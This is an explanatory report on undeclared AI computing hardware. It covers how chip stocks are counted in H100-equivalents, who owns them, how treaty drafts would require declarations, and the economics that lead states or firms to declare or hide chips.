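# Dark compute: why states and companies declare or hide AI chips, how a hidden stock shows, and the lawful alternatives

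## What undeclared compute is and who might hold it

Dark compute is AI computing hardware that its holder has not declared to the authority entitled to know of it. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. For AI, it comes mostly from specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with enough electricity, cooling and networking to run them together. Training an advanced AI model occupies thousands of these chips for months, so an official who knows where the chips are also knows roughly who could train one. Governments that restrict chip exports and researchers who draft AI treaties both rely on this. Concentrated production makes their work easier. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

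Whether a chip counts as dark depends on the authority, because the same hardware can be declared to one government and contraband to another. For example, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a Chinese AI company had disclosed to Beijing $92 million of servers containing banned Nvidia chips (listed in Hoover Institution, 2026).

### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in performance that simply counting them is of little use. Analysts therefore convert every stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing performance. The H100 is a data-centre chip that has been on sale since 2022. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses this definition, and the research group Epoch AI, which publishes the most detailed public estimates of the world's stock, uses essentially the same one. US export rules instead use total processing performance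 (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on.

TPP converts easily to H100e. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that a US rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 750 H100s, which works out to about 16,000 TPP per H100. The chip's specifications give nearly the same figure: an H100 performs just under 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,000 by 16 gives 16,000. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion such operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, or about 0.15 of an H100's. A shipment of 100,000 H20s therefore equals about 15,000 H100e.

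H100e figures are based on peak specifications, and Epoch AI warns that actual performance may vary. The H20, for example, counts as 0.15 of an H100, but it is worth more than that when a company runs a finished model for its users. Memory speed matters a good deal in that work, and the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100 does.

One H100e needs roughly a kilowatt of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to enforce an AI treaty, equates a 10-megawatt site with about 10,000 H100e.

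### Four conditions, and the duties behind them

An inspector who finds chips missing from a list needs to know what kind of list it is. Chips can be in any of four conditions.

Chips are both declared and monitored when their owner has reported them and an outside party checks their use. No states have this arrangement with each other yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, in which the United States and China move nearly all their chips into licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in.

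Declared but unmonitored chips are a more familiar case. The owner files a number and nobody inspects the machines, which is how most reporting duties in business work. The new US rule includes such a duty. US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need no licence for advanced chips but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Such filings can be false, and according to the United Nations brief, self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside verification.

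Some chips are undeclared because no rule requires their owners to declare them. This is probably the usual situation for AI hardware today. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 per cent of all existing AI supercomputers. The rest could be missing from the public record without their owners having broken any rule.

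In the strict sense, dark compute means chips that a holder has a duty to declare but does not. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes such a breach under a hypothetical treaty. States would notify an international organisation of the existence, location, specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips. A state would violate the treaty if it possessed many such chips at undeclared locations, but not if it had only a few stray servers.

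In the strict sense, compute is undeclared only if someone had a duty to declare it, and few such duties exist. As of early December 2026, no general international obligation to declare AI chips is in force, though drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. No state has signed any of these drafts.

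National reporting rules are incomplete. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with very large computing clusters (Sheppard Mullin, *Commerce Takes On AI*, 2024). The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations, so only the largest sites would have had to report. The proposal implemented an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

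Malaysia, which has a fast-growing data-centre industry, is preparing its own disclosure requirement. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) they import. The GPU requirement will cover only chips under US export control, and the government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

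A company that buys GPUs for its own data centres in Malaysia has so far had no general duty to tell the government how many it holds. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that journalists asked Johari about allegations that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He answered that if the company bought the GPUs for use in its own data centres, he could not see which law would support an investigation. Megaspeed says it takes its export-control obligations extremely seriously, and The Straits Times later reported that Malaysian agencies were still verifying the matter.

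### China's 1,882 exaflops

In the spring of 2026 the press gave "dark compute" a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported that Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced on 21 April that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, compared this figure with China's entries in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and found it more than 6,000 times higher. The article said some experts saw a "dark pool" of compute.

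Much of that multiple comes from number formats. The Top500 benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulation needs. AI work can use shorter numbers, which a chip processes much faster. The ministry's announcement did not name a format, but Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives an earlier official figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025 and labels it as 16-bit. Later in its article, the South China Morning Post made its own adjustment and arrived at 120 to 230 exaflops, which lowers the multiple from 6,000 to between 380 and 730.

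Chinese official figures also vary widely, apparently for the same reason. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites the ministry's figure of 90 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2024. Half a year later, the figure was 788 exaflops. A change of format is a much more likely explanation than China installing almost eight times its existing stock in six months.

The rest of the multiple comes from comparing a national total with a voluntary list. Owners choose whether to submit a machine to the Top500, and Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced ones. In June 2026, LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaflops, as The Stack's *China's CPU-only supercomputer tops power list* (2026) reported. Dongarra (2026) dates the start of its hardware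 development to 2023. If the rest of the list stayed as it was, this entry cut the unadjusted multiple from 6,000 to about 750. None of that drop came from newly reported AI chips, because LineShine runs only on general-purpose processors.

A fairer test is to convert the ministry's figure into H100 equivalents (H100e), the unit that outside analysts use. At 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each H100, 1,882 exaflops is about 1.9 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners held 1.12 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million from the demand for AI services in China, nearly the same as a colleague's separate estimate. The ministry's figure falls between these estimates, as does an earlier official figure from China's National Data Administration. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally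 in intelligent computing power* (2026) reported that figure as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e.

This conversion depends on the 16-bit label, and the Chinese totals may include older or weaker chips that Epoch AI leaves out. Even so, it undercuts the argument in China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* that the gap was too large for methodology to explain and that Western estimates had not been capturing China's capacity. Those estimates were about the right size. The capacity was missing from a supercomputer ranking, which nobody designed to measure it. *The Dark Pool* does say that it uses "dark" to mean opaque to standard measurement, not to suggest a conspiracy.

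The ministry also wasn't hiding anything when it announced a total of 1,882 exaflops at a press conference. But that total is not a declaration of chips, because it doesn't identify owners, sites or chip models. From here on, this report uses "dark compute" only in its verification sense.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

Any search for undeclared chips starts from the known owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. The table gives figures for the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates and the totals that Koopmanschap and Barten draw from them, and its third line is calculated by subtraction.

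| Owner | Million H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | about 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 | about 11% |
| Other named companies, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and xAI | about 8.4 | about 42% |
| Chinese companies together | 1.12 | just over 5% |
| All other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 | about 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

The 3.36 million in the last group is what remains in Epoch AI's model after it has allocated everything it can to known owners. Epoch AI builds the estimates from sellers' revenue, analysts' reports and buyers' capital spending. It has no full breakdown of the remainder, which includes chips held by small companies with nothing to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. There is room, but an owner unknown to Epoch AI may still be known to the firm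 that sold the servers. Nvidia may not know the owner, since it often sells through server manufacturers and other distributors.

A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million H100e to named companies outside China, but its catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only 15 per cent of the world total.

Not all of these chips are switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. The range depends on how long installation takes. The remaining 4 to 8 million were lawfully in warehouses, in transit or on half-finished sites, so an inspector who visited only working data centres would miss them.

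Finally, the user of the chips is often not their owner. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e, and it rents nearly all of it. An owner's declaration can therefore be complete and honest without showing who is training what.

### Who might hold dark compute

Treaty designers worry most about states, because a state runs the customs service, electricity records and police that an outside inspector would otherwise rely on. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A has the two governments trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and assumes that a cheating state has hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent. At the end of 2025, that share of the stock would be about 300,000 H100e, the size of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The 1.5 per cent is an assumption for a scenario, and nobody has observed such a stock.

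A company may also hold chips with its state's knowledge, as the Chinese firm with the $92 million of servers did. The national authority then has its declaration, and the chips are dark only to an outside body that is also entitled to one. Under a treaty, this case would come close to the first, because a government that knowingly leaves a stock out of its national return is itself concealing it. The two cases are already hard to tell apart. Reuters reported in March 2026, in another story listed by the Hoover Institution (2026), that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers with restricted AI chips, and it is impossible to tell from a headline whether such a buyer acts for itself or for the state.

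When companies hold chips without their government's knowledge, the government has reason to help the inspector. Johari described such a case in Malaysia, where some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). An analyst told The Straits Times that data centre operators who provide only the building and the power may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the chips.

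Criminal and other private groups are the least documented holders. Smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips, but they pass them on to buyers, and a gang or sect with its own large cluster remains hypothetical. Such a group would struggle to build one unnoticed, because thousands of chips need money, skilled staff and a conspicuous power supply. A smaller cluster would be easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, and 750 H100s need less than one megawatt. How much a small private holder matters therefore depends on how few chips it takes to do something dangerous. If that number stays in the tens of thousands, inspectors can concentrate on states and large companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think it may fall, and they argue that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement that would fail first.

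## Deciding which chips must be declared

A rule that requires chip declarations must specify which chips count, how small a holding must be to go unreported, when the duty to declare starts, who files, what the filing contains and how often it must be updated. Two published designs answer most of these questions. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adapts the declarations that states make about their uranium and plutonium. Baker sketched the scheme to show that inspectors could check chip accounts with methods already tried in nuclear treaties, and he does not recommend it as policy.

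The other design is Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI describes the numbers in it as guesses that need more study.

| | Baker's nuclear-style design, 2023 | MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 |
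|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them | Any cluster above 16 H100e |
| Deadline | None given | 120 days after entry into force |
| Contents | Existence, location, specifications, unique identifiers | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, links between chips |
| Updates | Regular | At least every 90 days, plus 14 days' notice of any transfer |
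| Where chips may be | Factories, data centres, stores, destruction sites, or briefly in transit | Declared sites open to inspection; smaller lots anywhere |

### Which chips count

Baker does not settle which types of chip must be declared. For simplicity, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the existing list in the US export rules. Those rules cover a chip based on its total performance, its performance density (roughly, performance for its size) or whether its maker markets it for data centres. The US government has already had to revise these criteria once, because a fixed definition does not suit a market that changes every year.

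MIRI's draft depends less on labels. It counts a chip as an AI chip if its designer made it mainly for AI or its owner could effectively repurpose it for AI. A "covered chip cluster" is a set of these chips whose combined processing performance or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The chips must also share a building, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or run workloads together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building qualify.

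The memory test matters for chips like the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of memory. Under the performance test alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s without exceeding the limit. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

It is hard to decide whether gaming cards should be declared. Scher and Thiergart warn that people might one day pool them for a training run, much as cryptocurrency miners pool their machines. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice such a large attempt. Requiring people to declare cards in their homes would be a serious intrusion. The draft's bandwidth figure is meant to exclude ordinary households, whose internet connections are slower than that.

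Baker includes chip-making machines because, if a state truthfully reports every such machine and everything it produces, there is no secret production and every new chip starts at a declared place. A chip can then become hidden only if it leaves a declared place. MIRI's draft covers production in a separate article. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to installation, and any plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

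### The smallest holding

Proposed thresholds vary widely. The US reporting proposal of 2024 would have covered only sites with about 100,000 H100s, the US rule of November 2026 sets the threshold at about 750, and MIRI's draft sets it at 16. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, focuses on holdings of thousands of chips. It adds that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands may be more practical, because the leading developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025.

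MIRI based the threshold of 16 chips on its draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. An owner just under the threshold could therefore train a small model, but a banned run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident. MIRI also admits that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find, and that the threshold might have to drop to 8.

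To see how the choice of threshold matters, suppose a country has 1 million H100e. The figures are illustrative, because there seems to be no public count of owners by size of holding. Twelve owners have more than 10,000 each and 800,000 in total. Another 40 owners, with 1,000 to 10,000 each, have 120,000 in total; 200 owners with 100 to 1,000 each have 50,000; and 600 owners with 16 to 100 each have 24,000. The last 6,000 belong to 1,500 small owners. The final column uses MIRI's assumptions about speed for a single owner exactly at the threshold.

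| Threshold (H100e) | Owners who must report | H100e lawfully unreported | Time for one owner at the threshold to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 200,000 | about 1 day |
| 1,000 | 52 | 80,000 | about 12 days |
| 100 | 252 | 30,000 | about 4 months |
| 16 | 852 | 6,000 | about 2 years |

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 H100e requires only 40 more owners to file, and they declare an average of 3,000 H100e each. Lowering it from 100 to 16 adds 600 owners, who declare an average of 40 each. One country then has more filers than there are nuclear facilities under international safeguards worldwide, which Baker puts at about 700. MIRI proposes consolidating small clusters. Their owners may have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, while large private data centres stay where they are and keep their owners.

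If the aim is only a reliable national account, a threshold of 1,000 or 100 may be low enough, as long as sellers report the smaller sales. If they don't, a threshold of 1,000 leaves 80,000 H100e that the authority cannot tell apart from a hidden stock. MIRI's draft partly meets this need by requiring governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, though they need not register every loose chip.

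If the aim is to stop forbidden training, the last column matters more than the total left unreported. Even the 6,000 H100e below the lowest threshold could reach 10^24 operations in about two days if somebody pooled them efficiently. The protection is that 1,500 owners would be hard to bring together, so the rules against splitting a large stock into small lots matter as much as the threshold. The draft forbids owners from breaking up a cluster or rotating chips among sites to avoid declaring them.

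But its test depends mainly on buildings and network links, so a company with 15 unconnected H100s in each of 1,000 buildings could argue that it lawfully holds 15,000 undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues instead count all the chips that one entity controls, wherever they are, and a drafter could use both tests. Baker and colleagues also recommend a margin, because a cheat could do half of a forbidden run on undeclared chips and the other half secretly on declared ones. Setting each limit at half the amount that causes concern would address this.

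### When the duty starts

MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to locate their covered clusters, make an inventory, consolidate them in declared sites and file the register. That looks tight. MIRI expects intelligence services to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters could require new buildings. Scher and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. (How an authority traces those older chips belongs with the compute balance, further on.)

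The commentary on the draft offers a staged alternative, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100e enter the register within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller sites later. This suits inspectors who are still building capacity, but it gives holders of smaller stocks more time to hide them. In the invented country, 200,000 H100e could still be outside the register on day 40.

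Article V sets a filing deadline but no common counting date. If an exporting state counts its chips on day 20 and the importing state counts on day 110, chips shipped between those dates appear in both registers. If the importing state counts first, they appear in neither. A single reference date for everyone would prevent this and add almost no burden.

### Who files

In both designs, the state files the declaration and answers to the other parties, but companies supply the figures. Nuclear treaties work the same way, with governments requiring each facility's operators to keep accounts. Scher and Thiergart would have data-centre operators register the chips they own and update the entry when a chip changes owner.

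A host that only rents out space, like those in the Malaysian cases, may not know what its tenants have installed. So the owner should report serial numbers, the host should report its tenants and their electricity use, and the maker should report what it shipped and to whom. A false filing then has to agree with two others written by different parties. Baker and colleagues see another advantage in clear duties. A government or cloud company should normally spot a violation on its own territory before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one is some evidence of complicity.

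Taiwan needs its own arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and cannot easily join a treaty as a state. MIRI suggests modeling it on Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear accounts, through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

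### What goes into the register, and how it stays current

A detailed declaration helps an inspector even when it is false, because specific claims are easier to disprove. In Baker's example, if Russia reports only the total number of missiles it has, a foreign government needs to know about many bases before it can dispute the figure. If Russia reports a number for each base, one visit may be enough. Invented details also tend to contradict other documents. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

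Serial numbers let inspectors work by sample. They pick numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those exact chips. If N is the number of declared chips, M the number secretly removed and p the desired chance of catching at least one absence, the number of checks, on Baker's formula for a single round, is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N).

Suppose a state has declared 1 million chips and removed 10,000. Inspectors need to check only 230 entries in the register at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding a missing chip. This method can detect chips removed from declared sites, but not chips that were never registered. It also needs an identifier on every chip. Baker's design makes identifiers compulsory, while MIRI's draft requires them only "where available", which accommodates existing chips but weakens the check.

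Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that wants to move AI chips between updates, at home or abroad, must give 14 days' notice and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve. Inspectors may watch the move. If the chips will cross a border, both governments must agree with that body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report as soon as practicable, and inspectors check afterwards. Baker suggests adding a rule from nuclear practice that storage sites keep each chip for a minimum period. Otherwise an operator could always claim that the chip an inspector wants to see has recently left the site.

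Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Nobody may destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell their parts without permission. This strictness makes sense because a state that could write off chips on its own word could hide large numbers of them. If it had 1 million chips and claimed that 5 per cent had failed, it could account for 50,000 missing chips. Baker mentions the gentler alternative of storing retired chips until they are too old to matter.

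### What a list of sites gives away

Governments will object that such a register would help spies. Baker and colleagues reply by distinguishing between declaring ownership and declaring use. A declaration of use would cover a developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data and training code, and anyone who stole those could run the model or build on it. A declaration of ownership describes data centres. A competitor could learn from it how large a rival's fleet is, but could not use it to copy anything the fleet has produced. So a state can declare all its chips and still keep their workloads secret. A later section covers this arrangement.

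An enemy could still use the list to target missiles or sabotage. A register that records the links between chips, as MIRI's would, also shows which sites are best suited to training. Successive updates would show how fast a country is building. MIRI wants some of this exposure. Its notes on Article V favour consolidation partly because concentrated chips are easier to watch, and to disable if a state breaks the agreement.

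Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and physical shielding can reduce the danger. The precedent shows that hostile states can accept this kind of disclosure. But both powers also kept the positions of their missile submarines at sea secret, and a country that declares all its large data centres has no equivalent.

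Intelligence services have probably found the biggest sites, but not all of them. Epoch AI's public catalogue misses most of the world's compute, so most readers would learn a great deal from a full register. It would be sensible to restrict who can read it. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. The parties to a chip treaty could do the same and publish only national totals.

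### Do better algorithms make any threshold obsolete?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a threshold that is safe today may be far too high in a few years. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency triples every year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later.

According to MIRI's draft, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was among the near-frontier models of 2025 and took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. At the speed that MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s could complete that training in about two months. Even a reporting threshold of 1,000 H100s would therefore have let a single owner train such a model without declaring its chips.

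The usual reply is that states can lower the threshold. Baker said so in 2023, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026, expects states to adjust what counts as AI compute as algorithms improve. But a threshold can't fall below one chip. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10,000 chips has to drop to 16 within six years to keep catching the same model, and to a single chip about two and a half years after that. Chips also get cheaper. At the improvement of 1.3 times a year that Scher and Thiergart quote, the $500,000 set of 16 H100s would cost about $135,000 in 2030, and many more people would own one.

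MIRI's draft would ban research into better training methods to slow the process. Such a ban would be much harder to police than a chip register, but without one, any threshold tied to a fixed capability is temporary.

Lowering the number is also difficult. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can cut it immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the cut lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto. Each cut also covers chips that their owners had lawfully left undeclared, and the authority then has to find them. It would do well to collect sellers' records of small lots from the start, years before it needs them.

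A state could also cheat by spreading training over many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000. They argue that a state intent on cheating would pay for this even if it cost 30 per cent more. Google had already trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, though it had its own fast network between them. MIRI's 2026 summary still lists distributed training among the core difficulties, but gives no measurement of how well it now works for a cheat without such a network.

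This defeats a per-site threshold. A limit of 10,000 per building, for example, would miss all 20 data centres. A threshold that covers everything one owner controls is much less affected, as is MIRI's threshold of 16. Scher and Thiergart conclude from this that authorities should track chips rather than buildings. Finding the sites of an owner who ignores the duty to declare would still be difficult under any threshold.

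Baker and colleagues concede that no fixed amount of compute will keep a given capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to watch the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. The objection is much weaker for that purpose, because the largest owners also benefit from better algorithms and will probably keep building the most capable systems. A threshold in the thousands of chips could work for years, and it might rise. But a government that wants to deny everyone a particular dangerous capability has to keep lowering its threshold until nobody can enforce it, so it can only delay the capability's spread.

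## Making declaration pay better than hiding

Someone who is required to declare their AI chips can either comply or hide them. Declared chips run openly, with as much electricity as the owner can buy and the maker's engineers on call. Hidden chips do less everyday work, but they may offer something declared chips can't, such as a forbidden model that no rival knows about. The owner also has to weigh the chance of being caught and the likely punishment. Economists have analysed lawbreaking this way since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and an authority can use the same analysis to find where its efforts would change the most decisions.

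### The holder's calculation

Let D be the value of the chips in declared use and H their ordinary value in hidden use. The strategic premium, S, is the extra gain that the holder collects only if nobody ever finds the chips. P is the penalty, and q is the chance of discovery over the whole period. A holder who cares only about the average outcome will hide the chips if

H + (1 − q)S − qP > D,

which is the same as

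S > (D − H + qP) / (1 − q).

A modest yearly chance of discovery adds up. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a site each year, the chance that it stays hidden for five years is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so q, the chance that they find it in that time, is 41 per cent.

Suppose, for illustration, that over five years declared use is worth 5 units, hidden use is worth 3 and the penalty is 5. Hiding is then worthwhile only if the premium exceeds about 6.9 units, which is more than the full value of declared use. The table changes one assumption at a time.

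| Illustrative case | Chance of discovery over five years | Premium above which hiding pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 41% | 6.9 |
| No penalty | 41% | 3.4 |
| Penalty doubled to 10 | 41% | 10.3 |
| Declared use worth 7 instead of 5 | 41% | 10.2 |
| Yearly chance of discovery doubled to 20% | 67% | 16.4 |
| Yearly chance of discovery cut to 2% | 10% | 2.7 |

Doubling the chance of discovery does far more than doubling the penalty, because a holder who is discovered loses the premium as well as incurring the penalty. Raising the value of declared use influences even a holder who is certain that nobody will look. For that holder, q is zero and the penalty drops out, so hiding is worthwhile whenever the premium exceeds D − H. This threshold is 2 units under the starting assumptions and 4 if declared use is worth 7. An authority can raise D with faster grid connections, licences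 for newer chips and firm promises of confidentiality. It can also let owners keep a declared reserve, so that they don't need a secret one for emergencies.

The weakest assumption is that inspectors have a constant 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden site each year. They often miss a site for a reason that may make the same search fail again the next year. Suppose that one hidden site in five is poorly concealed, with a 50 per cent chance of discovery each year, and that the inspectors' methods cannot detect the other four. The average chance in the first year is still 10 per cent, but over five years the inspectors find only 19 per cent of the sites, and the premium needed to make hiding worthwhile falls from 6.9 to 3.7 units. An authority should therefore vary its methods instead of repeating one search every year.

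Informants are one way a hidden site can be exposed. If 50 people know about the site and each has a 1 in 500 chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is about 9.5 per cent. The holder can lower that chance by telling fewer people, but then has fewer people to run the machines.

The authority can set a company's penalty by law. Nobody can fine a great power, so its penalty is whatever its rivals would do if they found the hidden chips, such as imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty. If its leaders believe that a secret lead in AI would decide the balance of power, these threats may not deter them. The authority then has to reduce what the state would gain by hiding chips.

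### What a hidden stock costs its holder

Secrecy makes chips less useful, because a holder who avoids large, conspicuous sites has to spread training over small ones, which is slower. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, even though it used proper AI chips. This figure overstates the handicap for a government, which could lay its own cables between sites, but that would take construction work and mean more people knew about the chips.

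Owners of hidden chips also lose the maker's support, because returning a faulty unit or calling the maker's engineers would reveal where the chip has gone. This makes a large hidden fleet more expensive but not unusable, since a black market creates its own repairers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing Nvidia chips that US rules barred from the country, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month.

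Chips wear out too. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of those 220 faults had meant replacing a chip, the yearly failure rate would have been about 9 per cent. That is probably too high, because a restart or a repair fixes some faults. At 9 per cent a year, a holder who couldn't get spares would have 62 per cent of the stock left after five years and 39 per cent after ten.

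### Dilution as the world's stock grows

Even if a hidden stock never broke down, its share of the world's compute would shrink as the world's stock grew. If a cheat holds a fraction s of the world's compute and can't add to it, and the world's stock grows by a factor g each year, the cheat's share after t years is s / g^t. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026), is about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table starts from a hidden share of 1.5 per cent, the figure Astral Codex Ten gives for Plan A.

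| Years after the hidden stock stops growing | World stock frozen | Growth of 2.25-fold a year | Growth of 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.67% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.30% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.13% | 0.04% |

The faster rate comes from a boom without a treaty, and governments that inspect every new data centre might build more slowly. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029. To reach that from Epoch AI's 20.2 million at the end of 2025, the stock would have to grow about 2.15-fold a year, which is close to the older forecast.

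Dilution lowers the strategic premium on hidden chips when their value lies in being ahead of others, but the chips can still do everything they could before. At the speed MIRI assumes, 300,000 H100s, or 1.5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, could in principle repeat the training of gpt-oss-120B in about five hours. They could still do so when their share had fallen to 0.04 per cent. Dilution can therefore reassure a government that fears a rival's lead, but not one that fears a particular weapon design or dangerous model, unless the growing declared stock also supports defences.

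### What Plan A claims

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, relies heavily on dilution. Under the plan, the United States and China keep building chips under joint inspection but hold back research into better algorithms, partly because ideas can leak to a hidden project while inspected chips stay where they are.

A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes the project's supplement on covert projects as estimating that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project sees an 80 per cent chance that the true figure falls within this range, assuming that the United States carries out its side competently.

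The 1.5 per cent in Astral Codex Ten is a pessimistic case, just above the top of this interval. The commenter gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, which, according to a reply, does not yet allow for detection. That median would be 0.75 per cent of 200 million H100e, near the middle of the interval. The optimistic end, 0.1 per cent, would be 200,000 H100e.

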